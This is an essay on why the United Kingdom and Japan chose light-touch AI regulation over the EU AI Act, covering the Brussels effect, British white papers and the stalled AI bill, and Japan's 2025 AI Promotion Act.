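# Why Japan and the UK chose light-touch AI rules over the EU model

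## The EU model and how it was expected to spread

The European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through one binding statute, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its drafters hoped that other countries would copy it, as many had copied the EU's data protection law, and some scholars thought this likely. The United Kingdom (UK) and Japan seemed likely candidates because both are large democracies that trade heavily with the EU and have data protection laws that the EU accepts as adequate. Yet neither has an equivalent of the AI Act. The UK chose in a 2023 white paper to leave AI to its existing regulators, and Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets no penalties for companies.

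### What the AI Act requires

The Act mostly regulates uses of AI, which it sorts by risk. It bans a few practices outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*.

The Act allows high-risk uses of AI under certain conditions. According to the European Commission, these include uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control. The category also includes AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, has to manage the software's risks, keep records, give a human the means to intervene, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Lower-risk systems such as chatbots have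 only disclosure duties, so a chatbot's maker must let users know they are talking to a machine. The Act places no new duties on most other software.

This scheme is a poor fit for a model that can both draft contracts and write code. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no specific rules for such models, but legislators added some later. The Act calls these models general-purpose AI models, and their developers have certain duties regardless of how customers use the models. Under Article 53, a developer must write technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

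Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest the presumption. More than 30 models had passed that threshold by May 2026, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI, reported by Tech Jack Solutions. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft, and test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would.

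The general-purpose duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 get an extra year, until August 2027 (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

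The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* from the point of view of a lawyer who represents model developers. The Office had been cooperative before August, but in these letters it assumed that developers had already checked whether their models carried systemic risk, drafted their documents and appointed a representative in the EU.

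While this part of the Act was becoming firmer, the EU postponed another. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Those rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the final vote. National authorities also got another year, until August 2027, to set up "sandboxes" where companies can try out AI under supervision. Developers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 got until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content. But the Omnibus tightened the Act in one place, by banning systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

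The Council's release lists no change to the obligations of developers of general-purpose models. On those models, it only clarifies whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises a system that a developer has built on its own model. HaystackID, a legal technology company, also concluded that developers who had hoped for looser general-purpose rules did not get them.

To see what all this means in practice, imagine a company in California that has just trained a frontier model with 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold. It wants to sell access to the model in Europe and to run a chatbot on it. In the EU it must:

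- notify the Commission, within two weeks, that the model has crossed the threshold;
- appoint a representative in the EU;
- write the technical documentation, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary of its training data;
- test the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, secure the model, and report serious incidents;
- tell chatbot users that they are dealing with AI, and mark the chatbot's output so that other software can recognise it.

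Under the EU rules, an AI model developer needs no licence or prior approval. If it ignores its duties, it risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The same rules apply whatever the law in the developer's home country.

### Two ways for a rule to travel

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford named the process by which EU regulations take hold in foreign markets and legal systems without a treaty or other governments' cooperation. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford distinguished two forms of the effect. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules worldwide because they prefer one standard to several. In the de jure form, foreign governments write EU-style rules into their own law.

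Bradford sets five conditions for the de facto form. The market has to be too big for companies to give up. The regulator needs expertise and institutions, and it needs the political will to make stricter rules than anyone else. The rules must target something that cannot move away, which is why consumer protection spreads better than rules on capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical or unprofitable to operate differently in different places. Bradford calls this last condition non-divisibility and relies on it most to explain the effect. For instance, two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, and a product with privacy built into its design is expensive to build in two versions. Some companies could split their products but don't, because they don't want to be seen treating Europeans better than everyone else.

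Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this reasoning to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. In their account, a company decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the EU version elsewhere. They estimate that the EU accounts for 5 to 20% of world spending on AI, enough to make leaving unattractive. Whether the company sells the EU version elsewhere depends on how early in development the EU and non-EU versions must diverge. If a rule affects the training data, the company would need two models to offer separate versions. If a rule only requires an on-screen notice, the company can show it only to users in the EU.

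On that basis, Siegmann and Anderljung expected worldwide compliance for some high-risk products, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. They were unsure about the models the Act now calls general-purpose, partly because the draft had no rules for them.

The same logic applies to the duties listed above, so even a strong de facto effect would give people in Britain and Japan only part of what the Act gives Europeans. The Californian company tests its model before release, and if it fixes a danger in the model itself, every customer benefits. Anyone in the world can read the training-data summary. But incident reports go to Brussels, and the company can easily switch off the chatbot notice outside Europe.

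The condition about regulatory capacity also looks less secure than it did in 2022. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

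Siegmann and Anderljung describe four routes for the de jure form. A government may copy EU rules because it expects them to work. The EU may promote its approach in international bodies, such as those that set technical standards. Companies that already comply may lobby at home for the same rules, so that local rivals bear the same costs. The only clear EU example of this they found was an environmental management standard from the 1990s. Finally, the EU may reward countries that align with it.

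They thought other countries would probably adopt parts of the Act. This was especially likely for countries that trade heavily with the EU, as Britain and Japan do, because incompatible requirements would hinder that trade. However, they expected the detailed requirements for high-risk systems to spread more readily than the Act's overall structure, and they had noticed that Britain's 2021 AI strategy already leaned towards regulating sector by sector. They also distinguished governments that imitate a law before its results are in from governments that wait and learn from it. Since the Omnibus, governments that wait have had little to learn from, because the high-risk rules will not apply until the end of 2027.

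Others were more sceptical from the start. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels effect. Bradford, who in 2021 expected other jurisdictions to come round to the dangers of unregulated markets, has also grown more cautious. By October 2025, in the *Platform Strategies 2025 Closing Keynote*, Bradford treated it as an open question whether other countries would follow the AI Act and whether companies would apply it outside the EU. The keynote dwelt on two obstacles, the EU's difficulty in enforcing its digital laws against very rich companies and American threats of tariffs.

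### Why data protection law spread, and what the AI Act lacks

Much of the optimism about the AI Act came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, and the German chancellor Angela Merkel both called for a GDPR for AI. Japan and the UK have privacy laws close to the EU's, but they got them in ways that have no parallel for AI.

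Britain was an EU member when the GDPR took effect and kept the text as domestic law when it left, so it never had to decide whether to copy the regulation. The AI Act became law in 2024, after Britain had left. It would have applied there automatically if Britain had still been a member.

Japan had a more practical motive. The GDPR restricts the transfer of personal data out of the EU, but companies can send data to another country without further safeguards if the Commission declares that the country protects it adequately. Japan tightened its rules and received such an "adequacy" decision in 2019. Britain got one in 2021, which gives it a reason to keep its data rules close to the GDPR. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues more generally that countries were keen to meet the GDPR's standards to keep data flowing.

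The AI Act offers governments no such reward. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that the draft had no adequacy clause, and the final text has none either. The closest provision is Article 39, which lets testing bodies in another country certify products for the EU market if that country has signed an agreement with the EU. This could save exporters some money, but it does not depend on the country adopting a similar law, and it does not excuse anyone from the Act's requirements. A Japanese maker of hiring software has to meet the EU's rules to sell in Germany, whatever the Japanese parliament does. If Japan copied the Act, that company would benefit from designing to one set of rules, but companies that sell only in Japan would bear the costs of compliance and gain nothing from the alignment.

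### Who has followed so far

The missing reward cannot be the whole explanation, because South Korea passed a binding AI law without one. Its parliament adopted the AI Basic Act in December 2024, effective January 2026. Like the EU Act, it sets special duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending, requires labels on AI-generated content, makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative, and imposes safety duties on models above a computing threshold. South Korea left out the EU's bans, though, and capped fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The EU was also not the only possible model, since the Korean threshold of 10^26 operations also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that two countries with the same worries may reach similar rules independently, so resemblance alone does not prove influence.

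Few countries besides South Korea have followed the EU model. The think tank CEPA found that Peru had passed laws along EU lines and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* also cites Chile's legislature as emulating the Act. Bradford (2025), in an August newspaper article, counted Australia and India among the countries working on AI laws, though not necessarily ones modelled on the Act. Britain and Japan are therefore not unusual in declining to copy it.

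Companies have been more willing than governments to follow the EU model. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed.

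These signatures are weaker evidence of a Brussels effect than they look. The Act binds these companies in the EU whether or not they sign, and signing makes compliance there easier. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more predictable enforcement. A de facto effect would mean that the companies behave differently outside the EU because of EU rules, and signing the code does not show that they do. Such an effect is most likely to appear in the areas covered by the safety chapter, since a developer normally tests a model once for all markets. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, so they might well have run many of the same tests without it.

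## Britain from the 2023 white paper to the missing AI bill

On 29 March 2023, while EU legislators were still amending the AI Act, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published its alternative, a white paper titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply to AI and left the law unchanged. White papers set out policy and often precede a bill, but no bill followed this one.

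### Five principles and no new law

The principles are safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. "Contestability and redress" means that someone harmed by an AI system's decision should be able to challenge it. Each regulator decides what the principles require in its own field and applies them with the powers it already has. For example, the medicines regulator handles AI in medical devices, and the data protection regulator handles AI that processes personal data. Because some products fall under several regulators, the government promised a central team to keep a register of AI risks, look for gaps and help regulators coordinate. It ruled out a dedicated AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and interfere with the existing regulators.

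To show how this would work, the government invented a company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants. The AI Act classes such software as high-risk and gives its maker binding duties. In Britain, the government would encourage the equality, data protection and employment agency regulators to publish joint guidance on matters such as testing for bias and handling complaints. The company would still have to obey the Equality Act and data protection law but would have no duties specific to AI. The government acknowledged that a rejected applicant would gain no new rights.

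The principles did not bind the regulators either. The government expected to introduce a legal duty for them to "have due regard" to the principles, but only after a trial period and "when parliamentary time allows". A regulator under this duty would have to show that it had considered each principle, but could then decide that its sector needed no action. Some regulators had warned that they lacked the legal basis to take the principles into account. The government nonetheless reserved the right to drop the duty if the voluntary version worked well enough.

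### Why the government did not legislate in 2023

The UK government argued mainly that AI was changing fast, and that a statute written in 2023 might burden companies and then go out of date. It cited Sir Patrick Vallance, later Labour's science minister, who had warned in a review that regulating too early could stifle innovation. The government wanted to see how the principles worked before deciding what to put into law.

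The white paper also argued that the danger of an AI system depends on how it is used. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for a clothes shop needs less supervision than a similar one that helps diagnose patients. The government therefore refused to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. The white paper gave the example of critical infrastructure, where some uses of AI, such as spotting scratches on machinery, carry little risk.

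That passage does not name the AI Act, but critical infrastructure is on the Act's high-risk list. The example makes the EU approach look cruder than it is, since the Act covers only AI used as a safety component of such infrastructure. Both systems regulate mostly by use, but the EU legislature decides in advance which uses are dangerous and attaches binding duties to them, while British regulators decide case by case.

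In the white paper's foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that Britain had left the EU and was free to choose an approach that would make it an "AI superpower". The government had criticised the EU's draft more directly in a July 2022 policy paper. According to Burness Paull's *Deviation for innovation*, it objected that the EU's definition of AI centred on product safety, did not capture the technology's full application and might hinder innovation. Britain avoided a legal definition. It identified two features of AI systems, that they learn from data and that some act without continual human control, and left regulators to work out the details.

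Companies had complained that overlapping laws left them unsure what to do, and the government did not claim that the existing arrangements worked well. In another of its hypothetical examples, an insurer delays a product because it cannot tell which rules apply. The government hoped that guidance would clear up this confusion.

The government thought large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, but it considered specific rules for them "premature". It did suggest a possible legal duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The EU later used the same measure for its systemic-risk threshold.

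### Sunak's case for waiting, and the 2024 concession

Sunak defended the delay on 26 October 2023, a week before hosting an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme cases humanity might lose control of it. He said developers should not be "marking their own homework". But he would not "rush to regulate", because he believed Britain should presume in favour of innovation and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, the government would set up an AI Safety Institute (AISI), now the AI Security Institute, to test new models with the developers' cooperation.

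Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied the same day, in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), that Sunak was exaggerating this ignorance and overlooking years of research on how AI works and on its social risks. The objection is stronger for familiar harms such as biased hiring software than for frontier models, because developers do not always know what a new frontier model can do until they test it.

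Within four months the government conceded that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country", once governments understood the risks better. It did so in February 2024, in its response to the white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). According to Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024), this was the first time the government had recognised that voluntary commitments might not be enough.

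The concession followed from a weakness in the white paper's scheme. Regulators mostly deal with the companies that use AI, and often cannot reach the developer of the underlying model. The government gave another invented example, in which an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, who built it on a foreign company's model trained on biased hiring records. When the tool unfairly rejects a well-qualified applicant, equality law tends to hold the accountancy firm liable, although the firm may be badly placed to find or remove the bias. A duty on the model's developer would address the bias at its source.

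The binding rules that the government had in mind would apply only to the few companies building the most capable general-purpose models. The government would identify these models by the computing power used in training and by their results on tests of risky capabilities. Developers might have to disclose information about training data, manage risks and meet standards of corporate governance. These duties overlap a good deal with what the AI Act requires of the same companies.

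Before legislating, the government wanted to be satisfied that:

- voluntary commitments and existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- it had found targeted measures that would reduce them significantly;
- those measures would not unduly harm innovation and competition.

In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the government set no date for binding AI rules and did not specify what would count as a failure of voluntary commitments, but it promised an update on the new rules by the end of the year. It kept the "due regard" duty under review, gave regulators £10 million to build expertise, and asked several of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. Sunak lost the general election in July, before the update was due.

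### Labour's short bill

Labour promised to move faster. According to Bird & Bird's *What is the impact of the new “AI Opportunities Action Plan”*, it pledged narrow binding legislation for developers of the "most powerful" AI models in its first King's Speech in July 2024. The speech sets out the government's plans for a session of Parliament. On 26 July the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, repeated the commitment to legislate.

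Ministers planned a short bill. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that it would have required companies to give their models to AISI for testing, making an existing voluntary practice a legal duty. The bill had little in common with the AI Act's rules on hiring software or medical devices. Hogan Lovells' *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* predicted that the government would confine it to frontier risks to avoid seeming hostile to investment. Ministers meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024 but did not.

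In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote in the Financial Times that Britain could set its own course on AI rather than copy Washington or Brussels (quoted in The Guardian Nigeria's *British PM vows AI will usher in 'golden age'*). He said Britain would "test AI long before we regulate", so that any rules would be proportionate and based on science. In a speech at the same time, reported by Malay Mail (2025), he added that Britain now had freedom over regulation, much as Donelan had written in 2023.

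Wanting to understand models before regulating them is a coherent reason not to copy the AI Act, but a poor reason to delay the short bill. The bill's whole purpose was testing, and a legal right to examine models would have helped the government understand them.

Press reports instead attributed the delay to American pressure. Ministers had put the bill off until at least the summer because Donald Trump's new administration opposed AI regulation and they did not want to discourage investment by American companies, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. Computing reported that ministers feared a backlash from Washington. In February the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked foreign governments for "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, in a speech covered by the Law Gazette. Vance was talking mainly about the EU, but British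 ministers could infer that a UK bill might draw similar criticism. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, pressed the science minister on the missing bill and the American criticism, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump*.

There is less evidence for this explanation than the number of articles suggests, because TechRepublic and Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) both relied on the same Guardian report, which quoted anonymous Labour sources. Still, the explanation is consistent with the timing and with the content of the bill, since most of the companies that would have had to hand over their models were American.

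### A bigger bill, then no bill

In June 2025 Kyle postponed the AI bill until the next session of Parliament and broadened it to cover copyright as well as safety, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. People in government expected that session to begin around May 2026. The official reason for this second delay was that a broader bill would take longer to prepare.

The House of Lords was in a standoff with the government over AI companies' use of copyrighted work for training, and musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney had joined the campaign against the government's plans. A government source told The Guardian that the AI bill could be a "vehicle" for a solution. Tech Monitor attributed the loss of the original short bill to the wish to stay in line with the United States and keep AI companies investing in Britain. Both accounts may be right. Either way,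 the decision tied a fairly simple duty to submit models for testing to one of the hardest disputes in AI policy. By February 2024, a working group of developers and copyright holders had already failed to agree on even a voluntary code on copyright.

Ministers also refused to commit to a date. On 3 June the data protection minister, Chris Bryant, opposed an amendment that would have forced the government to produce a draft bill on copyright and AI by a deadline. Bryant argued that one Parliament cannot bind another and that no previous bill had contained such a clause (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Three weeks later a Conservative MP, Sir John Whittingdale, asked when the government would bring forward its AI proposals. Bryant replied that it would do so as soon as it had some.

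The delay did not reflect public demand for lighter rules. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, 88% of respondents thought the government should be able to stop AI products that pose severe risks.

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. Soon afterwards, the PoliticsHome article *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025) quoted Kyle's promise and urged Kendall to keep it. When a peer asked about the legislation in November, the government said it could not confirm the timing of any bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

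The prospect of an AI bill faded further on 3 December, when Kendall gave evidence to Onwurah's committee. Politico's Tom Bristow reported that Kendall had all but confirmed there would be no bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). Kendall was considering something more limited. The Online Safety Act was drafted before chatbots became popular, so some chatbots might fall outside it and require new legislation, as Hersey reported in *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers* (2025). On 15 December, Kendall (2025) gave Parliament a progress report on copyright.

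Kyle had wanted a bigger bill, but Kendall's department now publicly emphasised how much law Britain already had. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, wrote on 18 December that "AI is already regulated in the UK", citing data protection, competition, equality and sector-specific rules. The government would act where those proved inadequate. Another written answer from the department restated the white paper's position that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. On frontier models, it cited AISI's research into security risks.

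Lord Holmes, a peer who had introduced a private member's bill on AI, argued in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) that regulators with no AI expertise apply the principles unevenly and that some uses of AI have no competent regulator at all. His examples are people AI already affects, including job seekers, benefit claimants and scam victims. His complaint is therefore mostly about the white paper's approach to everyday uses, and the short frontier bill would not have addressed it. The government's answer is that equality and data protection law cover many of these cases. This is partly right, but it does not help where no regulator has the expertise or the powers to act.

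### Sandboxes in place of an AI bill

The new session opened on 13 May 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) lists 37 bills and draft bills, none of which is an AI bill. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) calls this absence "conspicuous". The official notes describe only the bills the government included, so they give no reason for leaving out an AI bill.

AI does appear in the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let ministers create sandboxes and relax or suspend any law that obstructs a trial. A hospital might test an AI medical device that current rules would keep off the market. If the trial went well, the government could quickly make the change permanent. The white paper also promised a sandbox, but at the time the government preferred to advise companies on complying with the rules.

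The government argued that slow regulation was driving companies away. It said that nearly a third of British AI start-up leaders were thinking of moving abroad because of complex regulation and a lack of capital. It also pointed to faster-moving rivals such as the United States, China and Singapore. It denied that the bill was deregulation, saying that trials would have safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. But the bill's AI provisions are about relaxing existing rules, and the notes mention no new duties for the developers of frontier models.

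The same bill would strengthen regulators' legal duty to consider economic growth and let ministers tell them what growth means in their field. In 2023 the government had expected to give regulators a duty to consider safety, fairness and the other AI principles, but three years later it had not done so.

### Two separate decisions

Conservative and Labour governments both declined to pass a broad statute like the AI Act for similar reasons: they believed that AI's risk depends on how it is used, and that Britain already had laws and regulators for most uses. American pressure cannot explain the original decision, because the white paper came out almost two years before Trump returned to office. The 2026 King's Speech also contained a bill to strengthen ties with the EU, so Labour was not avoiding EU rules in general. When Holmes renewed the call for legislation in a June 2026 debate (Parallel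 Parliament, 2026), even he asked for a law built on principles and outcomes.

Postponing a frontier law was a separate decision, and it is harder to reconcile with what the two governments had said. The Conservatives expected that Britain would eventually need binding rules for the most capable models, and Labour promised to introduce them. The argument for regulating uses does not count against such rules, because the Conservatives themselves explained in 2024 why a system organised by use misses general-purpose models. Labour's bill seems to have stalled first because of worries about Washington and then because ministers tied it to copyright, neither of which is an objection to the EU's approach. In May 2026 AISI still had no legal right to test a frontier model and needed its developer's consent.

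## Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act and the reasons for it

Until 2025 Japan had no law specifically about AI. Like Britain, it relied on existing laws, and it added guidelines for companies. The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet (Japan's parliament) passed on 28 May 2025, gave this arrangement a legal basis and put the prime minister in charge of it, but contained no penalties. Eighteen months later the government was preparing to add penalties for companies that offer the most capable AI.

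### Guidelines at home and a code at the G7

Two ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. The guidelines cover everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business, according to *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the government's AI Institutional Study Group's interim summary, which informed the Act. Their ten principles include safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, as well as innovation. The guidelines are soft law, so a company that ignores them faces no penalty unless it also breaks an existing statute.

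Japan had meanwhile started the Hiroshima AI Process as chair of the G7 in 2023. The process produced principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. Under the principles, developers should look for risks before and after releasing a system, and respond to incidents. G7 leaders endorsed the package in December 2023, and by May 2024 a wider group of 49 countries and regions supported it.

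The EU takes part in the G7, so Japan and the EU can use the Hiroshima process to agree on what developers should do without having the same law. The code has no sanctions, and each government decides how to make companies follow it. The EU wrote duties on testing and incidents into the AI Act, while Japan relied on guidelines. A developer that follows the Hiroshima code has probably done some of the work the EU requires, although Japanese law does not require it to do the rest.

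### A 2024 proposal for binding rules

The governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) considered going further. In February 2024, four lawyers and a professor from a working group of its AI project team drafted *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a proposal for the legal governance of frontier models. They argued that the EU, the United States and China were all moving towards legal rules for such models. By their account, Japan's industry-specific laws covered companies that provide or use AI, but it was still an open question whether the developers of frontier models needed rules of their own. Britain's Conservative government described much the same gap that month.

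By 11 April, when the project team published *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), the party's emphasis had shifted. The team recommended voluntary action as the basis, with soft law and only the "minimum necessary" binding law. The paper's subtitle called for Japan to become the world's most AI-friendly country. A government team was still considering binding rules in May. Its *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024) weighed soft law against hard law and included a separate section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. By November, in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2024), the Cabinet Office, which drafted the bill, was describing it to the government's legal advisers as a law devoted to promoting AI.

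One likely reason is that the international trend changed. Habuka (2025), in *Japan Shifting AI Strategy*, recalled that in early 2024 new AI laws had seemed imminent in the major developed economies, including the United States. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act* links the government's early preference for strong regulation to the international mood. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, two weeks before the study group published its summary. The revocation cannot have started Japan's change, because the LDP had put voluntary action first nine months earlier. The officials themselves gave innovation as the reason.

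### The study group's reasons

The study group began work in July 2024 and heard from 15 researchers, companies and other witnesses. Its summary cited a KPMG survey of 17 countries, in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country. Some 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, which put Japan in the middle. In a separate survey of 4,000 people, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against the misuse of AI and AI-related crime.

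The government used these figures to argue for the Act, though they might seem to support a law like the EU's. In *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a set of slides on the Act, the Cabinet Office gave two reasons for legislating: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about it. Officials hoped that a law addressing this anxiety would also encourage people to use AI. A draft of the plan that the Act requires put the share of people using generative AI at about 25% in fiscal 2024, according to a news report translated in thinknablog's *国民の生成AI利用、将来8割 政府の初基本計画案、全容判明* (2025). The surveys do not show whether people would accept a law without penalties as the regulation they had asked for.

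The study group argued that existing law already dealt with much of the misuse. It gave three examples of real cases:

- someone put celebrities' faces on pornographic videos, which was defamation and breach of copyright;
- someone used generative AI to write a computer virus, which the criminal code forbids;
- someone invented a woman with generative AI to cheat people out of money, which was fraud.

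It also listed the risks of AI next to the laws that apply to each. The list gives labour and disability discrimination law, among others, for biased hiring software, and "none" for the risk that humans lose control of an AI as capable as they are.

The study group thought that penalties make rules easier to enforce but can hold back the industry, and that a government needs time to define precisely what it is punishing. Guidelines are quicker to change but depend on companies' goodwill. The group also argued that because Japanese companies take compliance seriously, a new rule might make them avoid research and services that it did not forbid. It concluded that legal rules should be used only where voluntary efforts could not be expected to work.

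The summary describes the EU's AI Act at some length without attacking it. It does question the use of computing power to decide which models to regulate, which the EU and the United States had shared, because developers were already building capable models that did not depend on scale. Ministers were more interested in making Japan attractive to developers than in criticising Brussels. On the day of the summary, the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, told the study group that Japan's aim of becoming the world's most AI-friendly country was "unshakeable", according to Cabinet Office minutes. The Cabinet Office's English summary of Japan's law, *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, repeats this aim and adds a second, to be "a global model".

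### What the Act says

The Act is effectively a basic law (*kihonhō*), though not titled as one, because it sets principles and leaves the details to later plans and guidelines. Its purpose under Article 1 is to promote the development and use of AI to improve people's lives and the economy. Under Article 3, Japan should also keep the ability to develop AI itself, partly for national security. The same article calls for transparency and other safeguards because misuse can lead to crime, leaks of personal information and breaches of copyright.

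Most of the duties in the official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), fall on the government. It must:

- issue guidelines that reflect international norms (Article 13);
- collect information about AI, analyse cases in which its misuse has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice based on the results (Article 16);
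- adopt a Basic Plan for AI (Article 18);
- run an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and to which every other minister belongs (Articles 19 to 24).

The law firm One Asia Lawyers concluded in August 2026 that Article 7 was in substance the only one of the Act's 28 articles addressed to companies. Under Article 7, anyone who develops AI products or uses AI in business should try to use it to become more efficient and create new industries, and "must cooperate" with the government's measures. The wording is firmer than for citizens, who need only try to cooperate under Article 8.

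When the upper house passed the bill, it attached a resolution (*人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議*) asking the government to weigh the benefits of adopting AI as well as minimise its risks. It also asked for more research on alignment, which means making AI act in line with human values and intentions.

### No penalties and no clause on naming firms

If a chatbot is producing sexual images of real people, Article 16 of the Act lets officials study the case, ask the developer for information and advise it to change the system. If the developer refuses, the Act does not let officials fine it, search its offices or order it to do anything. The police can still investigate whoever made or spread the images, and other laws with penalties apply.

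The Act has no clause on naming companies, though publicity is sometimes described as its real sanction. Other Japanese laws do have such clauses. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act, for instance, lets the labour minister publish the name of an employer that ignores a recommendation. The closest wording in the AI Promotion Act is in Article 16, which lets the government "provide information" and take "other necessary measures". Officials could interpret this general wording as covering a public warning about a named company, but the Act does not specify when a company should expect one or how it could object.

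The Californian company from the first section therefore has little to do in Japan before it launches its model. It need not notify anyone, appoint a representative or publish a summary of its training data. The Act does not say whether it applies to foreign companies, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that discussions in the Diet indicated it does. So the company must cooperate with the government's measures, and the government expects it to follow the guidelines. It must also obey Japan's ordinary laws, such as those on personal data and copyright.

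A Japanese company may follow official advice to protect its reputation and its relations with ministries, but a foreign developer has less reason to. This is a problem for Japan because, as the study group noted, foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used there. The group warned that exempting them would put domestic companies at a disadvantage. It argued that a statutory duty has some effect on companies, including foreign ones, even without a penalty. It also suggested that officials could deal with a foreign company through its Japanese branch.

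### The first year of the Act

The government adopted the first Basic Plan in December 2025. An outline, *人工知能基本計画骨子（案）*, had four parts: faster adoption of AI, stronger domestic development, leadership on governance, and continuing changes in society. The draft that thinknablog translated aimed to double the share of people using generative AI to 50%, eventually reach 80%, and attract 1 trillion yen of private investment. The report criticised the draft's measures against misuse as abstract.

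On 19 December the Headquarters adopted the guidelines that Article 13 requires. The two ministries also updated the Guidelines for Business in March 2026. One Asia Lawyers warned companies that the lack of penalties did not mean they could do nothing, because these documents now set the standard of conduct in practice.

In August the government responded to worries about copyright by presenting more non-binding principles, on transparency for generative AI companies. *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper しんぶん赤旗, called the rules toothless because they had no legal force or penalties and left rights holders unprotected.

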